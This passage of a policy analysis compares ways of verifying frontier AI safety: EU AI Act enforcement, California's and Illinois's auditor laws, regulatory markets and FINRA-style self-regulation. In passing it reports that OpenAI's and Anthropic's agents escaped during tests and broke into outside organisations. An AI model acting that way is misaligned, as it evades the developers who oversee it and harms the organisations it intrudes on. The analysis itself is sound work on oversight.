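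Soder and Oueslati also wanted grants for new evaluators and more government testing bodies. These would ease the shortage more than a legal duty alone, which might only make existing evaluators more expensive.

### Notified bodies

The AI Act also gives a role to private certifiers called notified bodies, so named because a member state checks that they are competent and independent and then notifies the Commission. They certify some "high-risk" AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses, but not general-purpose models. If a company builds a diagnostic device for hospitals on Calder's model, a notified body may have to approve the device, but nobody has to approve the model.

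Even among high-risk systems, only some need outside certification. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies that make AI for recruitment or credit scoring check their own compliance. A company that makes a facial recognition system needs a notified body only if it has not fully applied the official European standards, or if there are none. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's existing approval procedure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

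| Assessor | Who chooses it | When it works | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluator under the Code | The developer | Usually before the model's release | The developer has to consider it when deciding whether to release the model |
| Expert appointed under Article 92 | The Commission | When the AI Office evaluates a model | The Commission can demand measures or recall the model |
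| Notified body | The company that makes the AI system | Before the system goes on sale | The company gets no certificate and cannot lawfully sell the system |

A company needs a notified body's approval before selling the product, whereas the AI Office has no such power of approval. But the company also chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body the same incentive to be lenient that a credit rating agency has. The Act tries to limit this by barring notified bodies from consulting work and having national authorities supervise them.

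Extending this system to frontier models would be premature. A notified body is most useful when a detailed standard leaves it little discretion, and no such standard exists for deciding whether a model is too good at hacking. A certificate for an AI system can last several years, far longer than a finding about a frontier model is likely to stay accurate.

### The first four months of enforcement

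According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

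The AI Office could use the answers about external evaluators to compare the terms that evaluators get across the industry, and then publish minimum terms without naming any company.

In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself.

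By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

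On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So by early December, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond requesting information, the first of its formal powers, in these cases. The panel could have issued an alert without the public knowing, because the rules do not clearly require alerts to be published.

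The investigations would also test the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks, but some legal experts doubt this. OpenAI never intended to sell the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If the Act covers only models on the market, the Commission might have a case about GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part, but not about the prototype. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the Act's safety duties to powerful models that companies use only internally.

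### Testing and enforcement in one authority

The main advantage of the European arrangement is that a developer cannot choose what the tester sees. If OpenAI had sent the Commission the misconfigured version of GPT-5.5 that it sent AISI, the Commission could have demanded a working version and fined OpenAI for withholding it. It also helps if test designers know what the enforcers will have to prove, because a result from a version that was never on sale may interest scientists but be hard to use against the developer.

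One drawback is that developers may tell an enforcer less. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and the Office will find it hard to keep that up with companies it may be about to fine. But enforcement can also encourage openness. Virkkunen said not every developer received a safety request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Developers have a reason to answer questions early if they expect this to spare them formal demands. The voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest this incentive does not always produce enough information.

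The Commission also recruits slowly. It appointed a panel of part-time advisers eight and a half months after applications closed, and most frontier developers release several models in that time. The Commission's legal right to see a model's weights is of little use without people who know what to look for. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check matters such as computing use and evaluation results for itself.

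Political pressure is harder to measure. The Commission wants European businesses to adopt AI, and the AI Office's scientific adviser works on adoption as well as testing. The Commission is also trying to persuade the United States to join a global agreement on AI while considering action against two of the largest American developers. It may have good legal reasons for taking months over the summer's incidents, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish a cautious investigation from one that officials have delayed to avoid a trade dispute.

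Publishing evaluation results separately from decisions on fines would reduce this problem. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to publish what it finds. If it had to release a summary within, say, 60 days, with dangerous details and trade secrets removed, the commissioners could still decide not to act, but they would have to do so in public. The testers should also form a permanent team whose head does not handle the cases against developers. These changes would keep the legal right of access, which is the best part of the European system, and give the EU some of the technical independence it now seeks from a part-time panel.

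## Private verifiers licensed or registered by the state

A government that cannot hire enough testers could license private ones and set only the outcomes they must achieve. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. They first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). American legislators have borrowed parts of the idea, but no state has yet adopted all of it.

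### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to remedy two deficits. Legislators and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn a goal such as "no help with biological weapons" into tests that keep up with new models. AI companies and standards bodies have more of this knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, the government would choose the outcome and private firms would work out how to achieve it.

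The outcome could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. The government would license several private firms that could show their methods achieved the outcome. Every company in the industry would have to buy services from one of these firms, but could choose which one and switch. The firms would compete on cost and efficiency, but should not compete on leniency, because the government would hold them all to the same outcome and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed it.

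Hadfield and Clark would let these firms, which they call private regulators, write detailed requirements and, with the government's authorisation, fine their clients. The verifiers in the American laws and bills of 2026 have narrower jobs, mainly examining a company and reporting what they find.

A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Canada accepts all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the training data audits. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, even though their governments never agreed on a method.

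### Calder hires a verifier

Hadfield and Clark also sketch a market for red-teaming frontier models against biological weapons. For Calder, the invented developer, it might work like this:

1. The government announces when it will start to license red-teaming firms, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. It appoints a group of experts to judge the applicants. At first the experts have only a general principle to apply. A firm's work must justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to help terrorists make certain toxins.
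3. The experts examine the applicants' methods and license three firms.
4. Calder compares the firms' prices and how much of its engineers' time each would need, and hires one called Marlow.
5. Marlow gets the model to help with a difficult step in making a toxin, and requires Calder to fix the fault.
6. The experts later test Marlow. If another team easily finds a second fault that Marlow missed, they can suspend its licence, and Calder has to hire one of the other two firms.

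The arrangement depends heavily on the sixth step, which is harder than it looks. Biological attacks are too rare to count, so the experts judge whether Marlow's methods deserve confidence. This means the licence is based on expert opinion about methods, although it was supposed to be based on outcomes. The government therefore still needs some of the scarce specialists it had hoped to leave to the private sector.

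Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need this expertise. They argue that supervision would become easier, because officials could oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That would greatly reduce the work for something like recruitment software. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a state might have to supervise as many verifiers as developers. For frontier models, the case for a market rests mainly on the hope that private firms will pay better than governments and invent better tests.

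### What California enacted

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The final text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply, and must describe their qualifications and the tests, measures and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess.

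An IVO may charge a developer the market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rule doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient IVO the next year, which was a large part of the problem with pollution audits in Gujarat.

SB 813 sets no outcome that a model must reach. The agency must convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards, and then report their findings to the legislature. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and those that do can decide by contract what the IVO may see. California has therefore adopted the licensing part of a regulatory market without the publicly chosen outcomes or the requirement that developers hire a verifier.

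The agency will also learn little about how well IVOs do their work. Each IVO must file a yearly report that summarises its methods and lists relevant changes to its governance and funding. The report need not name the developers the IVO assessed or give any results. An earlier text, which the reading group AI Among Humans quotes, would have required combined results, the remedies the IVO had prescribed and whether companies had carried them out. The legislature should restore these items, because the agency would find it hard to compare IVOs without them.

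The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Testing a model's hacking skills for a scientific paper would probably not count as a covered audit.

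Much of the relevant state law is in SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also protects whistleblowers, sets up a system for reporting serious incidents, and imposes fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. An earlier version would have required a yearly independent audit, with the results sent to the state's Attorney General. Legislators removed that requirement, so audits of a developer's framework are voluntary in California.

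Registration under AB 1405 is not a test of competence. An auditor pays a fee and supplies a description of its services, any qualifications it holds, the laws it audits against and its standard procedure. After that, it has to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and keep its evidence for ten years. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the main rules on conflicts of interest are:

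- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit its own work, for example a monitoring system that it designed for the same company.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
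- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can start negotiating for a job there the day after she finishes, so she has a reason to please the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

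If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem, and refer it to the Attorney General. AB 1405 itself sets no fines. Removal would ruin a small firm that only audits AI, but would hardly hurt a large consultancy for which AI audits are a sideline. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but the law does not provide for routine inspections like those American financial auditors undergo. The agency is therefore likely to learn of careless work only if an employee or a client reports it, and a client that received a flattering audit has no reason to complain.

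The auditor has to state in each report what it did not assess and what evidence it could not get. This is one of the best provisions in the law. Unfortunately, the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited.

The agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, enough to keep out some small nonprofits. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from taxes.

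### The disappearing liability protection

When SB 813 began in 2025, it was a rather different bill that would have let private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs) certify AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a developer sued over a certified model could have benefited from a legal presumption that protected it from liability.

Suppose a criminal uses Calder's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues Calder. Normally the patient would have to show that Calder had been careless. If the court also had to presume that a certified developer had behaved properly, the patient would need evidence strong enough to rebut that presumption, and Calder and its certifier would hold most of that evidence.

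This idea was attractive because it gave developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. But it also made a lenient certifier more valuable, because the certificate would be worth money in court even if it was inaccurate. If the certifier had made a mistake, the patient would have borne some of the cost.

By January 2026 the bill had changed to include a new state commission on AI standards, according to the Senate floor analysis, which names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, as the sponsor. In the June version, the commission would have had seven members and two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and another for developers who went well beyond it. The Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis reports objections from business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could master AI in fields as different as medicine, finance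 and transport. TechNet, a trade association, feared that companies would face conflicting rules in different states. The final law omits the commission and its standards.

The presumption is gone too. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Calder could show the court a good audit, and the patient's lawyers could challenge how the auditor did it. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

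This rule is sensible while nobody knows how reliable IVOs are. Courts can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one, which a presumption would have made difficult. But the rule leaves developers with little legal reason to hire an IVO, so demand will depend mostly on customers, insurers and future laws. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as the first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

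### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

Unlike California, Illinois requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must also publish a safety framework much like the one California's SB 53 requires. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any serious departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the public gets a summary.

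The developer still chooses its auditor, and the auditor mostly checks whether the developer has kept promises it wrote itself. SB 315 also directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are established for company accounts but barely exist for the control of AI agents, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have complied. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

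A February 2026 draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have put a state technology agency in charge of licensing IVOs. Legislators instead ordered a study by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The commission is to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do and how much a licensing scheme would cost.

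A budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the study. At AVERI's cost per person, this would pay one specialist for less than three weeks. The report was due on 1 November, but the commission had scheduled its last meeting of the year for 4 November, according to a JCOTS presentation (2026). The commission had apparently not published the report by early December.

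The draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, comes closest to a regulatory market. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set rules on their conduct and discipline those that broke them. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. CAISI would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

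An audit at AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, takes months, so two audits a year would keep an IVO at a developer almost continuously. The draft would also give CAISI much more work, because CAISI would have to judge the IVOs while still testing models itself. In 2026 it had a small budget and an acting director.

| Scheme | Does a developer have to hire a verifier? | Does the state approve verifiers? | Who gets the results? | Status in early December 2026 |
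|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Optional designation for IVOs; compulsory registration for compliance auditors from 2029 | The developer | Signed on 9 September |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | No | The developer and state officials; the public gets a summary | Signed on 6 July |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Not decided | Proposed in February, then dropped | Not decided | Study overdue |
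| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | Yes, CAISI would license IVOs | CAISI; the public gets combined findings | Discussion draft, not enacted |

### When the state cannot tell good verifiers from bad

Licensing verifiers is useful only if the state can withdraw licences from those that do poor work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models mathematically what happens when it can't. Each verifier decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies observe this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. In one case, a company is careful only if its verifier would probably catch it cutting corners, so a thorough verifier does the most good by deterring unsafe development, which leaves it no violations to find.

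This makes verifiers hard to reward. Suppose good tests cost Marlow $1 million a year for each client, and the government offers it up to $2 million per client. The table uses these invented figures in a simplified version of the model that leaves out the developers' own fees.

| What the government pays for | Marlow is thorough, so Calder is careful | Marlow is careless, so Calder cuts corners |
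|---|---|---|
| Every client | $1 million profit | $2 million profit |
| Every unsafe company that Marlow catches | $1 million loss | No profit or loss |
| Every client, unless Marlow misses a fault it should have found | $1 million profit | No profit or loss |

A flat payment encourages carelessness because the state pays good and bad verifiers the same. A bounty for catching unsafe behaviour fails because a verifier good enough to deter that behaviour has nothing left to catch and so earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend a third payment rule, which they call a "vigilant incentive".

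The figures in the last row assume that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share q of them, a careless Marlow keeps an average of (1 − q) × $2 million. Being thorough then pays only if q × $2 million is more than $1 million, so the government has to discover more than half of all misses. If it discovered only 5 per cent, it would have to offer more than $20 million per client to make being thorough pay.

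Bova and colleagues therefore describe regulatory markets as a complement to government expertise, not a replacement for it. Their model has 50 verifiers and 50 AI companies, many more than frontier AI has, and real companies may not know how thorough their verifier is. They also warn that generous payments can lead to too much regulation when the risks are low. But officials who cannot recognise a missed fault have no good way to reward the people who would have found it, and this basic result doesn't depend on those details.

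In a real market, developers would also choose and pay their verifiers. If the state cannot measure quality, a developer will prefer a verifier that asks for less. Assigning verifiers to developers would prevent this, and the results from Gujarat suggest that it could greatly improve honesty. But it would also remove the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better tests. A reasonable compromise would be for the state to assign the work and have verifiers compete for it, giving more to those that do well when a government team repeats their audits.

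### Too few verifiers and too few disasters

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Each private verifier needs several clients so that it can lose one without going bankrupt. If each needed at least two, five frontier developers could support only two verifiers, and suspending one of them would give the other a monopoly.

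Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and measures that make it easier to switch verifiers. These would prevent one firm from taking over the market but would not create more customers. Verifiers would find somewhat more customers in a global market and among the many companies that build products on frontier models. Checking those products requires partly different skills, though, so a firm that earns its income by checking hospital chatbots may be of little help in investigating whether agents could escape a developer's control.

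The state would also struggle to judge verifiers by their results, because disasters are rare. Suppose a good verifier and a bad one each have five clients, and each client's chance of causing a disaster in a given year is 1 per cent with the good verifier and 3 per cent with the bad one. After ten years, the good verifier has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one disaster on its record, and the bad one has about a 22 per cent chance of none. Even ten years of results would therefore be very weak evidence, and a state that withdrew licences after disasters would often punish the wrong verifier.

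Self-driving cars have enough minor accidents to show within months whether a verifier's clients are safer than average. Disasters involving frontier AI are too rare for this, so the state would have to use substitutes such as near-misses, faults that it plants, and repeated tests. Each can mislead. For example, a verifier that is good at finding planted faults may be worse at finding new ones. But these substitutes would provide far more data than disasters do.

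### The PIP breast implants

A serious failure in Europe's system of private certifiers illustrates several of these problems. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. European law required a notified body to certify PIP before it could sell the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German one. PIP then filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared.

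TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the industrial silicone. The inspectors checked the company's quality system but did not test the implants or examine its business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

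PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and French courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier had been negligent, so it would be unfair to blame the failure simply on a lenient certifier protecting its fees. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Even an honest certifier could therefore do roughly what the law required and still miss a fraud that lasted for years.

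An IVO could easily make the same mistake with Calder. If it read Calder's safety procedures and tested the model Calder supplied, it would not notice that customers were getting a different version with weaker filters. It would need the right to visit without warning, to sample the product customers use, and to compare Calder's statements with records that Calder did not write for the auditor, such as bills for computing power. European law now requires surprise inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years, but SB 813 and AB 1405 do not require any.

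AB 1405 might have helped a little in the PIP case. An auditor under that law would have had to report any important evidence within the scope of its audit that it had not seen. But the report would have gone only to PIP, not to the surgeons.

The French breast-implant maker PIP was eventually exposed because its implants ruptured often enough for surgeons to notice a pattern. Regulators of frontier AI may get no such warning before a major disaster unless companies have to report smaller incidents and somebody checks which verifier had approved the model involved.

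### What supporters reply

Fathom, which accepts no corporate donations, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the IVO model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate, whereas at present a developer can be all three. This is a good argument for the full model, in which the government sets outcomes, but a weaker one for the law that California passed, because nobody has yet set the standard and an IVO proposes its own methods.

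Fathom also offers developers "legal clarity" in return for opting in. The enacted version of SB 813 provides very little, because courts are free to decide how much weight to give an audit. This may disappoint developers, but it protects the public from a certificate that covers more than the IVO could check.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, defended the June version of SB 813 by arguing that technical rules in a statute can become obsolete before they take effect. This is a strong argument for letting somebody update the rules, but it doesn't show that a private firm with paying clients should do it. The commission that the Alliance supported would have updated the rules, but legislators removed it.

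Hadfield and Clark answer the objections about leniency most directly. They themselves cite the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX, and conclude that both were failures of public supervision. The agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal oversight, and the Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to check Boeing's work. They add that having several verifiers gives a government several sources of information, and that each verifier has a reason to expose a competitor that cheats.

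The last point is plausible but depends on verifiers being able to see one another's work. If Calder leaves Marlow for another firm, the new firm may notice that Marlow overlooked something obvious, but a confidentiality clause could stop it from telling anyone. The state should make such clauses unenforceable when a verifier reports to its licensor. The reply about supervision is correct, but it makes the proposal depend on a government willing to pay for supervision. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and write that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will.

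Anthropic has also proposed ways to fill some of the gaps. Its June 2026 policy framework, as the Assembly committee describes it, would require independent evaluation and leave evaluators largely free to publish criticism if they protect confidential information. It also suggests that governments explore licensing and arrange public or pooled funding. Together, these changes would make evaluators much less dependent on developers than SB 813 does. OpenAI would also prefer compulsory assessment at the federal level, though it called California's laws a step in the right direction.

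### What California has to build first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can check. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step. They write that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

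They also note that officials have yet to decide how detailed the developers' safety frameworks should be. An auditor can rarely find that Calder broke a promise to take "appropriate measures" against biological misuse. But if Calder promises to test each model without its filters, and to delay release when novices do much better with the model than with a search engine, the auditor can check the test records and the release date. Without specific promises, the state will learn very little from an audit of compliance with SB 53.

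Incident reports could supply some of the data on outcomes that frontier AI otherwise lacks. Under SB 53, companies and the public can report serious incidents, and Singer and colleagues list how to sort these reports among the decisions California has to make. The state could also record which auditor had examined the company before each incident and what the auditor had said. A single incident would not prove that an auditor was careless, but if an auditor's clients repeatedly had the kinds of incidents it had judged unlikely, officials would have reason to inspect its work.

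The timetable in SB 813 would seem slow if AI research were automated. If the agency waits until its January 2028 deadline to designate the first IVOs, their first yearly reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest. By then, developers may have built many new generations of models. The agency could designate a few IVOs provisionally in 2027, with a fixed expiry date, and learn from their work before it sets the permanent criteria.

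Above all, California needs its own technical staff. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million on the auditor registry. At AVERI's cost per person, that would employ about 11 to 22 specialists, though the estimate was for running a registry, not repeating audits. A team of this size could reexamine a few audits a year and judge whether the original auditors had done the work they described. The state should have at least that ability before it makes verification compulsory, and a record of reliable audits before it gives verified developers any protection in court. Hiring the team will not be easy. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI.

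## An industry-funded body that polices its members

A government can also leave rule-writing and inspection to an industry-funded organisation. AI companies that favour this approach usually cite FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but most of its power comes from federal law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a similar body without a law or a government supervisor to back it.

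### How FINRA works

Firms that trade shares and bonds for the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the law requires nearly all of them to join FINRA too. Its more than 3,000 member firms pay for most of its work through fees based on factors such as revenue, staff numbers and trading volume. FINRA also licenses individual brokers and watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

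Suppose a firm sells retired customers investments that are far too risky for them. FINRA could deal with this in four stages:

1. FINRA's staff draft a rule on suitable investments and its board approves it. The SEC then normally invites public comment and accepts or rejects the rule.
2. FINRA's examiners inspect the firm. It must hand over its records, and its employees must answer questions. FINRA can punish them for refusing.
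3. If the examiners find a breach and the firm will not settle, enforcement staff take the case to a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and can bar individual brokers from the industry.
4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules and can punish FINRA if it neglects its duties.

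The table separates what FINRA gets from the law from what any private body could adopt.

| Feature | What supports it at FINRA | What a voluntary body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law | Invite companies to join |
| Fees | A firm has to pay to stay in the market | Sign contracts for several years |
| Rules | They bind every member once the SEC approves them | Bind the companies that sign, under contract law |
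| Examinations | A firm that refuses can lose its right to trade | Inspect whatever members have agreed to show |
| Discipline | Expulsion usually ends a firm's business | Expel a company, which can then carry on as before |
| Public majority on the board | FINRA's by-laws, which it cannot change without the SEC | Adopt the same rule, which members might later change |

Only the last feature is easy to copy, and even there the SEC makes FINRA's version more secure.

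Government supervision also protects member firms from FINRA. American courts are wary of letting a private organisation use public power without a public authority to check it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A body that could keep AI models off the market would face similar legal challenges, so Congress would have to give a public authority the power to review the body's decisions.

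Despite this support, FINRA has many critics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA restricted no firms at all.

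FINRA is also an odd precedent for testing products before release. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* notes, citing Politico, that FINRA has little involvement in approving new investment products. It mostly supervises how firms behave. An AI body could copy FINRA's legal structure but would learn little from it about how to decide whether a model is safe to release.

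### What Hassabis proposed

The idea became popular after the American government intervened in two model releases. In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. Neither company had an established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

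Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposes an American standards body that would work like FINRA under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin. Developers would share these models up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective, and then become a condition of deployment in the United States. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

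The tests would include hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. It would consult the companies in developing the first tests and later write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. This order is sensible because few people can write such tests, but during the first stage the companies would know roughly what the tests would contain. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

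His essay says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but he told Axios that independent members would form a majority. An independent majority would be a much stronger safeguard, and the written plan should include it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a tougher body, an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear plan for making the reviews compulsory. Hassabis leaves a serious gap here by not saying who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or by when.

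### The Treasury's version

A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The story, carried by Claims Journal, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and that it was meant to satisfy banks, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted more predictable rules. The report did not specify which tests the body would run or who would pay for it.

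The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulator, but it has no particular expertise in viruses or cyberattacks, and Thomas notes that it lacks the arrangements for secret work that testing for these dangers needs. Congress has put other agencies in charge of self-regulators for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, so Kahn seems to be wrong that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, and separate it from NIST, which is not a regulator.

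A full version would need an act of Congress, whichever agency supervised it. The SEC's current powers concern securities, and the president cannot order every developer to join a private body and obey its rules. He could set up a more limited version without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect the companies from antitrust lawsuits. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to developers that followed the agreed standards.

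### Why the White House draft stalled

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. This was separate from the June order on voluntary testing, which the president had also postponed before signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Stan writes that the draft order for the body did not win enough support inside the administration. Another summary of The Information's reporting, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, puts more weight on opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, because both men can speak to the president directly.

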